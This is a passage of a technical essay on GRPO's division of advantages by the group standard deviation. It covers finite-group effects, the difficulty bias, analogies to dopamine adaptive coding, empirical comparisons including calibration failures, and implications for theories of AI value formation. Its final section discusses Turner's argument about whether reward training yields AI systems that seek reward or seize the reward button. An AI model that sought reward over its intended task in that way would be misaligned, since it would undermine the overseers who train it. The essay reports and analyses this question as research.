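where $p$ is the success rate at which training settles. The analysis assumes that every round of training finds the best available policy. With a reference success rate of 0.1 and a very strong penalty of $\beta = 1$, training settles at 0.23 without the division and 0.45 with it. Most of this difference has a simple cause. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

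### How small groups limit the effect

The arcsine objective describes very large groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, added an exact formula for the update from a single group of any size. Write $\bar g_+$ for the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct completions and $\bar g_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. The correct completions make up a share $\hat p$ of the group and each has advantage $A^+$, so together they contribute $\hat p A^+ = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = \sigma$ times $\bar g_+$. The wrong ones contribute $-\sigma$ times $\bar g_-$. The update is therefore

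$$\hat g_{\text{scaled}} = \sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad \hat g_{\text{unscaled}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

In a language model, the size of the training update has two factors, $\sigma$ and the length of the bracket, which can be much greater for one prompt than for another. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as exactly the size of the update. This is true of their simplest model, which has one weight per prompt, because the bracket then always equals 1.

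Averaging over groups, they found that the scaled update is smaller than the large-group formula predicts by a factor of about

$$1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}$$

For groups of eight, this approximation gives 0.94 at a success rate of 0.5, close to the exact 0.93. At a success rate of 0.05, it gives 0.67, while the exact factor is 0.54. At 0.01 it is negative, so very hard prompts need the exact calculation.

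Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, derive a finite-group factor that supplies it. The formula implies that the weight on a small gain can never exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for groups of eight. When success is very rare, a mixed group nearly always has just one correct completion, and $\sqrt{G-1}$ is the scaled advantage of that completion. The table gives the weights for several group sizes:

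| Success rate | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=64$ | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |

In groups of two, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so the division doesn't favor any prompt. In groups of eight, a small gain at a success rate of 0.01 counts 1.4 times as much as one at 0.5, while under the arcsine objective it would count five times as much. The arcsine objective therefore exaggerates how much the division shifts the balance between prompts when groups are small.

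### The difficulty bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, named this shift the "question-level difficulty bias". Very easy and very hard questions have nearly equal rewards within each group, so their standard deviations are small and dividing by them gives these questions more weight. They contrast this with the common practice of dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which divides every question's advantages by the same number and so doesn't change the questions' relative weights. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also doesn't divide by the length of each completion, which they regard as a separate source of bias.

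The name is slightly misleading because the division gives very easy questions as much weight as very hard ones, about 10 at success rates of both 0.99 and 0.01. A trainer who wants to favor only hard questions can multiply the scaled advantages by $1-\hat p$, one of the variants that Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze. In large groups, the weight is then about 10 at a success rate of 0.01, 1 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 0.99.

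#### Why medium prompts still have the largest updates

Bay and Yearick write that GRPO gives extra weight to extreme prompts, but also that evenly split groups produce the largest updates. These statements sound contradictory, but both are correct. The extra weight multiplies the gradient of the success rate, which is small to begin with when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. If the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong completions has the same length for every prompt, the updates in very large groups are proportional to these numbers:

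| Success rate | Without the division, $p(1-p)$ | With the division, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 10 |

Both the unscaled and the scaled update are largest when a prompt's success rate is 0.5. At a success rate of 0.01, the unscaled update is about 25 times smaller, but the scaled one is only about five times smaller. Scaling therefore gives prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 more weight than they would have if the objective were the plain success rate, though still less than prompts with medium success rates.

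The same thing happens in a group of eight. If only one completion is correct, its scaled advantage is 2.65. If four are correct, each has a scaled advantage of only 1, but these add up to 4, so the correct completions get more total weight in the evenly split group.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the total update from problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7%. It would lower the share from problems between 0.4 and 0.6 from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share from the extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Both calculations leave out differences between problems in the length of $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$, and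 these differences could be large in a real language model.

#### Is "bias" a fair description?

The scaled update is a statistically biased estimate of the gradient of the success rate, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues note. Whether the bias is a fault depends on what the trainer wants to maximize. The average success rate already depends on which prompts the trainer puts in the training set, and Okonkwo and colleagues prove that changing how often each prompt comes up changes the objective in the same way as changing its weight.

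Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.1 and half have 0.5. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes the direction of the average update in the same way as drawing 62.5% of the prompts from the harder half and leaving the advantages unscaled. Many trainers would consider that mixture reasonable, but the division sets it automatically and keeps changing it as the model improves.

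### Dopamine responses that adjust to the spread

This leaves open whether an individual completion's advantage is still a prediction error. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the advantage's sign, and a reward equal to the group mean still gets an advantage of zero. But the advantage is no longer measured in units of reward. If a grader gave ten points for a correct completion instead of one, every ordinary prediction error would be ten times as large, but the scaled advantages would be the same.

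Dopamine neurons behave similarly to the scaled advantage, so the scaling may not disqualify it as a prediction error. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) trained monkeys to associate pictures with different amounts of juice. Two seconds after seeing one of three pictures, the monkey got either nothing or the amount associated with that picture, with equal probability. The amounts were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 ml. Juice always increased the neurons' firing, and by about the same amount for all three volumes, although the largest prediction error was ten times the smallest.

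A scaled error gives the same result. For a reward of $x$ or nothing with equal probability, the mean and the standard deviation are both $x/2$, so

$$\frac{x - x/2}{x/2} = +1$$

whatever the value of $x$. The neurons hadn't simply reached their maximum firing rate or failed to distinguish the amounts. When the juice came without a picture, they responded more strongly to 0.5 ml than to 0.05 ml. A second monkey, with pictures that promised one of two nonzero amounts, showed the same kind of adjustment.

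Tobler and colleagues suggest that this adjustment makes good use of a neuron's limited range of firing rates by reserving it for the differences the animal is likely to meet. At one point they describe it as division by the variance, but their results don't fit a literal reading. Dividing $x/2$ by the variance, $x^2/4$, gives $2/x$, so the smallest amount of juice would have produced the largest response.

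#### Adjustment in people

Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, looked for the same effect while people were still learning. Participants in a brain scanner repeatedly guessed the size of the next reward, then saw the actual amount. Rewards came from distributions with standard deviations of 5, 10 or 15. A cue told participants whether the spread was small, medium or large, but they had to learn the actual numbers from experience.

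A prediction error of a given size produced a larger response when the spread was smaller, both in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons and in the ventral striatum. In the midbrain, the error divided by the standard deviation explained activity that the undivided error could not, but not the reverse. People whose brain responses adjusted more also made more accurate predictions, though this is only a correlation. The participants' behavior suggested that they adjusted only partly for the spread.

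*Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues, 2017) later tested whether dopamine was involved in this adjustment. Participants received a placebo, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors (sulpiride) or one that stimulates them. The placebo group showed the same adjustment as before. Sulpiride weakened the adjustment in both brain regions and made predictions less accurate, while the stimulating drug had no significant effect.

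These results are a good reason not to require prediction errors to be in units of reward. Neuroscientists still call the signal a reward prediction error after finding that the brain scales it, so it would be inconsistent to deny GRPO's advantage that name only because it is divided by the standard deviation.

#### Range or standard deviation?

The evidence doesn't support every part of GRPO's scaling. *Adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* describes neurons as adapting to the range of available rewards, which differs from their standard deviation. With 0/1 rewards, the range is 1 both for a prompt the model solves half the time and for one it solves a tenth of the time, so dividing by the range would scale both prompts equally and introduce no difficulty bias. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second.

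Tobler and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the range from that of the standard deviation, because the two amounts of juice were always equally likely, which makes the standard deviation half the range. The human experiments also changed both together. The parallel with dopamine is therefore strong for the size of the reward, but these experiments don't show that the brain gives extra weight to cues with rare outcomes, the way GRPO does for prompts.

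The monkeys also kept information that GRPO discards. When a picture appeared, their neurons fired more if the expected amount of juice was larger, so the animals had a signal of that amount before the scaled response to the juice. GRPO has no such earlier signal, so if one prompt offers ten points and another offers one, the scaled advantages don't reflect the difference.

The reason for scaling is different too. Diederen and colleagues argue that an error is less informative when rewards fluctuate widely, so a learner should change its prediction less in response. GRPO stores no prediction that noisy rewards could distort. It also doesn't have to fit its errors into a neuron's narrow range of firing rates.

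### A spread that includes the outcome

The most serious mismatch is in the source of the spread. In the monkey experiment, the picture announced the possible rewards two seconds before the juice, and *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes the neurons as already sensitive to the average and spread by the time the juice arrived. In the human midbrain, the adjustment to the spread grew stronger over many trials. GRPO, by contrast, divides by a spread that the completion's own reward helps to determine.

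In a group with one correct completion and seven wrong ones, the wrong ones all receive zero reward, so the standard deviation of their rewards is zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of all eight rewards, which is 0.331 only because of the correct completion. A surprising success therefore increases the standard deviation that GRPO uses to scale it.

RLOO leaves a completion's own reward out of its baseline, but leaving it out of the standard deviation as well doesn't work. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.1, the other seven completions in a group of eight all fail 48% of the time, so their standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor.

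We can work out how much the estimated spread distorts the surprise. If a trainer knew the true success rate, a correct completion would get $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. In groups of eight it gets less on average:

| Success rate | Correct completion, exact mean and spread | Correct completion, average in groups of eight | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.93 | 7% |
| 0.1 | +3 | +2.09 | 30% |
| 0.01 | +9.95 | +2.58 | 74% |

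The average advantages of wrong completions shrink by the same percentages. Without scaling, the reduction is one eighth on every prompt, so a slightly larger step size can correct it, but with scaling the reduction varies by prompt and no single step size can correct it for all of them.

#### When rewards aren't 0 or 1

With other kinds of reward, the estimated spread can cause larger problems. Suppose a reward model scores seven completions at 0.50 and the eighth at 0.51. The eighth gets a scaled advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct solution to a hard problem, though the difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model. A learner that already had an estimate of how much scores usually vary would compute a small scaled error.

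The extreme case is a group of two, where scaling keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as Gao and colleagues point out. The better completion gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, regardless of the size of the gap.

Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse what the model learns when rewards depend partly on chance. Suppose one kind of answer always scores 0.6, and another scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. When a pair contains one answer of each kind, the first kind wins 60% of the time. Scaled advantages therefore make the first kind more likely, even though the second earns more on average and unscaled advantages would favor it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) attributes models' overconfident predictions on tasks with random outcomes to this division.

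With 0/1 rewards, it would be fairly easy to build a closer match to the dopamine findings. A method such as SPO stores an expected reward $\hat v$ for each prompt, which also gives an estimate of the standard deviation, $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}$, before the model writes anything. The trainer could divide each error by that estimate, and neither the expectation nor the standard deviation would depend on the new outcome. But a correct answer to a prompt with a stored $\hat v$ of 0.01 would then get an advantage of 9.95, nearly four times the largest possible in a GRPO group of eight. If the stored $\hat v$ were too low, a single correct answer could cause a very large update. In GRPO, each outcome affects the mean and standard deviation used to score it, which makes the advantage a less accurate measure of surprise but limits how far one completion can move the model.

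## What happens in training with and without the division?

When a problem has a fixed right answer, dividing by the standard deviation usually makes little difference to a model's final accuracy. Some of the larger differences favor dividing, and others favor leaving the division out. When the reward depends on a random outcome, the division can make a model severely overconfident. Many comparisons of training with and without the division also change something else, such as the size of the training steps.

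### Dr. GRPO removed two divisions at once

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with their own Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the MATH dataset, with 0/1 rewards. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

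Dr. GRPO also drops the division by completion length, and that change is a more likely cause of these results than dropping the standard deviation. All completions in a group share one standard deviation, so dividing by it can't favor a long wrong answer over a short one. Dividing by length favors the long answer because it spreads the same penalty over more tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.375, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token of the longer answer gets a quarter of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets.

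*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation because a longer answer also has more tokens to penalize. It argues instead that a negative advantage makes the token that ends a response less likely, so the model tends to keep writing. This would happen with or without either division, since neither changes an advantage's sign. But it doesn't explain why Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were shorter, so the length division probably matters as well. Neither explanation involves the standard deviation.

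### The division also lengthens the steps

In a group of eight, removing the division makes the advantages two to three times smaller. If the learning rate stays the same, the model may learn more slowly and more stably just because its steps are shorter.

How much this matters depends on the optimizer. Adam, which most language-model training uses, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so it largely cancels a constant factor in the advantages. It doesn't cancel either the change in the balance between the reward and a KL penalty or the differences between prompts in the same batch.

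A fairer test replaces the division with a fixed multiplier. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does this for open-ended writing tasks with graded scores. It multiplies the unscaled advantages by 6, which is the same as dividing every group's advantages by a standard deviation of about 0.17. Rewards rose faster and peaked higher than with GRPO's division. According to the paper, this is because the division inflates small differences between graded scores. The paper describes the division as often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards, where this problem is smaller.

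### Problems with fixed right answers

Several teams have compared the two versions on math problems, where a program can check the answer. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, the developers tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by a larger minibatch's, and not dividing at all. They found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how response length grew.

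*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tests the division on Countdown, a game in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH in groups of 16 and compared many ways of computing the advantage. The table gives the average accuracy each paper reports.

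| Model and test | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, Countdown | 60% | 85% |
| 3 billion parameters, Countdown | 86% | 84% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, eight mathematics benchmarks | 34.24% | 34.23% |
| 3 billion parameters, eight mathematics benchmarks | 42.80% | 42.51% |

Only the first row shows a large difference. There, the share of problems that the model solved in all 32 attempts was 66% without the division and 36% with it. The effect nearly vanished in the larger model, which suggests that it depends on the details of the run.

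For the two mathematics rows, Wang and colleagues also tested RLOO, which scored 34.75% with the smaller model and 43.05% with the larger one. In groups of 16, RLOO's advantages are 16/15 times the unscaled GRPO advantages. If the methods differed only in their advantages, as Wang and colleagues say, Dr. GRPO and RLOO were almost the same method. Yet their scores differed by about half a percentage point at both sizes, which is more than the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. That gap could therefore be noise, so these experiments can't show whether the division helps or hurts.

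### Does the division reward lucky guesses?

Wang and colleagues make a more specific complaint about GRPO. On a multiple-choice question, a model can get the right answer by guessing, and GRPO gives that guess the same advantage as a properly reasoned answer. If $p_r$ is the probability of solving the question by reasoning and $p_g$ is the probability that a guess is right, the success rate is

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

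Suppose a model solves 10% of four-option questions by reasoning and guesses on the rest. Its success rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.325$, and fewer than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning. Problems without options can also have guessable answers. In MATH, 56% of the problems have a short answer such as a small whole number or a simple fraction, and a model that always answered "2" would be right 2.7% of the time.

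Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one completion in 16 is correct, its scaled advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, compared with 1 for each correct completion when half the group is correct. Without the division, the ratio between these two advantages falls from 3.9 to 1.9. But guessing seldom produces a group with only one success. On a four-option question, 16 guesses include four correct ones on average, which gives each a scaled advantage of 1.73, and exactly one correct guess only 5% of the time.

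The error signal's failure to distinguish luck from skill is also hard to count as a flaw, because the grader gives both completions a reward of 1, and even an exact reward prediction error would be the same for both. Only a grader that checked the reasoning could distinguish them.

To reduce the effect of guesses, Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance. Every correct completion gets the same advantage $c$, and the wrong ones share an equal total penalty:

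$$A^+ = c, \qquad A^- = -c\,\frac{n^+}{n^-}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong completions. If these are counts within the group, as the paper defines them, SignBalance is the unscaled advantage divided by the group's share of wrong answers, apart from the constant. It swaps one weighting of prompts for another, which favors prompts that the model usually gets right.

The smaller model averaged 36.61% with SignBalance and 34.24% with GRPO, and the larger model averaged 43.78% and 42.80%. As the theory predicts, most of the smaller model's gain came on tests with a limited set of answers. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, it scored 35.4% with SignBalance and 29.5% with GRPO. On MATH-500, where guessing helps less, it scored three points lower with SignBalance than with GRPO. The 6.3-point gain on SAT questions probably amounts to four questions,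 because the scores move in steps of 1/64.

The other results in the same experiment don't fit the claim that the division is to blame. DAPO keeps the division and scored 36.2% on AQuA, slightly more than SignBalance. Dr. GRPO drops it and scored 26.0%, the lowest of all the methods. SignBalance may be a better weighting for these models, but simply removing the division did not help them with multiple-choice questions.

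### One divisor for the whole batch

Unlike GRPO's division, dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch doesn't change the prompts' relative weights, and *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that it leaves the best policy unchanged. REINFORCE++ and RLOO++ both divide this way, but REINFORCE++ subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, while RLOO++ subtracts the leave-one-out mean for each prompt.

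This makes REINFORCE++ a poor test of the divisor alone, because its baseline ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes this problem in training a model to rewrite search queries and documents. With batch normalization, query difficulty dominated the advantages and the model learned almost nothing. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by a standard deviation worked best, though only after the advantages were further rescaled. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, REINFORCE++ was close to GRPO, at 34.22% and 42.30%.

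Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, tested RLOO++ on Countdown with a model that could use a calculator. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded on 1,024 new problems:

| Method | Divisor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 35.8% |
| RLOO | None | 56.6% |
| RLOO++ | Batch | 56.8% |
| GRPO | Group | 44.8% |
| DAPO | Group | 66.0% |

RLOO and RLOO++ performed almost equally, as one would expect if a shared divisor mainly changes the step size. GRPO did much worse because its training collapsed after about 30 steps, while the other methods ran for at least 100. Xu and Wang attribute the collapse to the unstable standard deviation of small groups, but DAPO divides by the same quantity and did best. They argue that DAPO avoids the problem by discarding groups with equal rewards. However, those groups have zero advantages in GRPO, so they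 can't add noisy ones. The GRPO run also had a KL penalty ten times as large as RLOO's and much tighter clipping than DAPO's. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse.

*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO, provides better controlled evidence. The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems, with eight completions per prompt. Removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy problems, where rewards are often nearly all equal. The team attributes this to the difficulty bias, but describes the test as using batch-level statistics. A divisor shared across the batch can't favor one prompt over another, so the improvement more likely came from avoiding overly large updates.

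Their preferred method subtracts the group mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Combined with equal weighting of all tokens, it beat GRPO and DAPO on average over six mathematics benchmarks. This is some evidence for using the same divisor across the batch, though the token weighting may account for part of the gain.

### Why the division might help

The strongest theoretical defense of the division is that it sets a suitable step length for each prompt. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, start from the standard idea in optimization that a learner can safely take longer steps where the slope of its objective changes slowly. They prove that, for a simple kind of policy, the slope of a prompt's success rate can change only slowly when the variance of its rewards is small. Very easy and very hard prompts have little variance, so the learner can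 safely take longer steps on them, and dividing by the small standard deviation lengthens those steps.

Their theorems give a minimum expected gain in success rate for each step, based on the squared length of the gradient. With the step sizes that they use, the guarantee for GRPO is $0.4/\sigma$ times the guarantee for plain REINFORCE:

| Success rate | $\sigma$ | GRPO's guarantee relative to REINFORCE's |
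|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0995 | 4 |

GRPO's advantage here comes entirely from taking longer steps on prompts with a success rate below 0.2 or above 0.8. That still supports the division, because raising the learning rate for every prompt could make the steps too long for prompts of medium difficulty. But the guarantees are lower limits on speed, not measurements. The proofs also assume that each problem has only one correct completion, that training uses the exact gradient, and that learning from one prompt doesn't interfere with learning from another. With groups of eight, the estimate of the standard deviation is rough.

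Ge and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K and MATH. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation beat both no division and a single shared divisor. The advantage over a shared divisor makes a difference in average step size a less likely explanation for the gains. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when the standard deviations of different prompts had diverged. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

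They also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that selects prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards. If a prompt's standard deviation is a fifth of another's, the trainer picks it a fifth as often but divides its advantages by a number five times smaller. The two effects cancel on average, so the update again follows the plain success rate. This variant kept a small lead with the larger model, which suggests training can benefit from adjusting step lengths without changing its objective.

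*Dr. MAS* (2026) reports another case in which finer scaling helps. Several agents, each with its own 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, worked together on search tasks. Sharing one mean and one standard deviation among all the agents worked badly because agents with different roles had different reward patterns. Giving each agent its own standard deviation helped more than giving each its own mean, and doing both worked best. The comparison doesn't include a version without division, so it supports using separate divisors rather than a shared one but doesn't show whether dividing is better than not dividing.

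### Rewards for being different

The division has less predictable effects when a reward depends on the rest of the group. Gao and colleagues examined it in an appendix to their work on GRPO as a tournament. A 9-billion-parameter model chose among four answers of different quality and got a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. The table gives the share of its choices that should go to the best answer once training settles:

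| Group size | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 |

In groups of four and eight, the trained model came within 0.01 of the shares predicted for scaled GRPO. By the paper's formula, a share of about 0.54 would maximize the group's reward. The division therefore moved the model closer to the intended behavior in groups of four and eight, but it made almost no difference in groups of three and six. On the GlobalOpinionQA survey questions, the division slightly increased GRPO's error, from 0.491 to 0.508 in groups of two and from 0.181 to 0.207 in groups of four. The division doesn't reliably correct or worsen GRPO's problem with such rewards.

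### When the outcome is random

The division does the clearest harm when a model has to predict something uncertain. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec trained models to state the probability $\hat p$ that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is $\log \hat p$ if the event happened and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it did not. Stating the true probability maximizes the average reward.

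Their first experiment used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, and each question had one random yes-or-no outcome. A very small model chose a prediction from 0.01 to 0.99. The second experiment used results from real biology experiments. Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene with CRISPR would strongly affect a cell, and the researchers tested it on genes that were not in its training data.

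They measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened. The calibration error is the average gap between the two. Accuracy is the share of predictions on the correct side of 0.5.

| Method | Calibration error, made-up data | Accuracy | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
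| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the made-up data, the model trained with GRPO learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. A category with a true probability of 0.6 got the same prediction as one with 0.95. All four methods were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

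This experiment isolates the division much better than the Dr. GRPO comparison because none of the Qwen3-4B runs divided by response length, and changing the amount of clipping on the made-up data made almost no difference. However, GRPO's validation reward in the gene experiment began to fall early, and Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated a late version of the model. The 0.292 is therefore the result for that late version rather than for the best model GRPO produced during training.

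#### How a correct error becomes a misleading one

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a group has two completions, one predicting 0.7 and the other 0.8. Both are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.8 | Unscaled advantage of 0.8 | Scaled advantage of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.223 | +0.067 | +1 |
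| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −1.609 | −0.203 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.639 | −0.014 | +0.4 |

Predicting 0.8 scores slightly better than predicting 0.7 most of the time and much worse the rest of the time. Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so the model learns to prefer 0.7. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so only their frequency matters and the model learns to prefer 0.8. The same calculation then favors 0.9 over 0.8, and so on up to 0.99.

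The general rule takes only a little calculus. If the predictions in a group are all close to $\hat p$, the average reward for raising a prediction slightly changes at the rate

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

which is zero when $\hat p = p$. The spread of rewards in the group is proportional to $1/\hat p$ when the event happens and to $1/(1-\hat p)$ when it doesn't. Dividing each term by its own spread leaves, up to a constant,

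$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The current prediction no longer appears in the formula. If the event is more likely than not, training always pushes the prediction up, even when it is already too high. The same is true of the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Bereket and Leskovec found the same kind of distortion in simulated advantages with that reward, though they didn't train a model on it.

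They also found that the distortion is small at first. When a model's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, scaled and unscaled advantages both follow the true ones closely. As the predictions gather around 0.7, the rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence. Overconfident predictions then become more common, which weakens the penalty further.

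Subtracting the group mean causes no such problem, although the mean is an unusual expectation here. If all the predictions are close to 0.7, the prompt's value is −0.61. But the group mean is about −0.36 when the event happens and −1.20 when it doesn't, and a larger group won't bring it closer to −0.61. All the completions are scored against the same outcome, so the mean includes the effect of that outcome, and subtracting it leaves a fair comparison between predictions.

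The standard deviation also depends on the shared outcome, and dividing by it removes the information that a confident mistake is penalized more than a confident success is rewarded. A divisor chosen before the outcome would keep that information. If both unscaled advantages in the example were divided by the same number, the average for 0.8 would still be negative. Using a single standard deviation computed over a large batch should have nearly the same effect, because one outcome hardly changes it.

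## What does the answer change for theories of how AI systems acquire values?

The answer matters more for some theories than for others. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. His argument holds whether or not a group-relative advantage is a reward prediction error. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains human values through a learned critic that judges thoughts as they arise, but GRPO and RLOO do not train such a critic. Language models carry some information about their own chances of success, but no experiment has shown that training uses it.

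"Values" here means what a system tends to seek or avoid, including in situations it never met in training.

### Byrnes: a critic for thoughts

Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, describes in the magazine Asterisk how Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies rewards for food and warmth, and also for play and social bonding.

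Innate circuits can't contain concepts that a person learns later. If a scientist makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague, the shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes's solution is a large set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors. Each one uses activity in the learning subsystem to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as crying or fleeing. Learning keeps the connections that improve the prediction and lets the others fade, so a learned idea can come to trigger an innate reaction.

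One of these assessors predicts valence, which is roughly how rewarding a thought is overall. It acts as a critic, and in Byrnes's account it learns from dopamine signals that are much like TD errors. The thought of meeting a friend can then feel good before anything rewarding has happened, and the brain can use that feeling to choose between plans.

Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details but cites some evidence for it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning center. That would suit a brain with many separate predictors. GRPO and RLOO, by comparison, give each completion a single number.

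Marblestone also says that developers don't train language models this way. Byrnes's theory is about brains and future AI systems that might work more like them, so nothing about GRPO could refute it, though applying it to a model trained with GRPO could be a mistake.

### Turner: reward as a cause of habits

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward's only role in training is to change the system. Many researchers had instead assumed that a capable system trained on reward would end up wanting reward.

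Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, such as those for recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. But its training has strengthened computations about trash, not the button, so it has no obvious motive to seize the button.

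Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a robot that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward.

Turner restricts the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. One could object that this is a narrow class of learners, but it includes GRPO and RLOO. The argument requires that reward change the policy, and it applies whether the trainer subtracts a prediction, a group mean or nothing from the reward.

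Language models have weakened one part of the case. In 2022, Turner reasoned that a system would form other habits long before it learned what reward was, so training would have few thoughts about reward to reinforce. In 2025, Turner conceded that a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so these thoughts could occur early and grow stronger. Turner now considers reward-seeking systems more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

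### What a trial-level error carries over

Turner's view that reward strengthens habits needs one correction for GRPO and RLOO, because the advantage, rather than the reward itself, determines what is strengthened. Training can weaken a habit that receives positive reward every time if that reward is below the group's average.

Using prediction errors instead of raw rewards matters less for the values an AI system acquires than it seems, because a valid baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Any effect on values that comes from that average is the same either way. The prediction error does change which completions contribute to each update.

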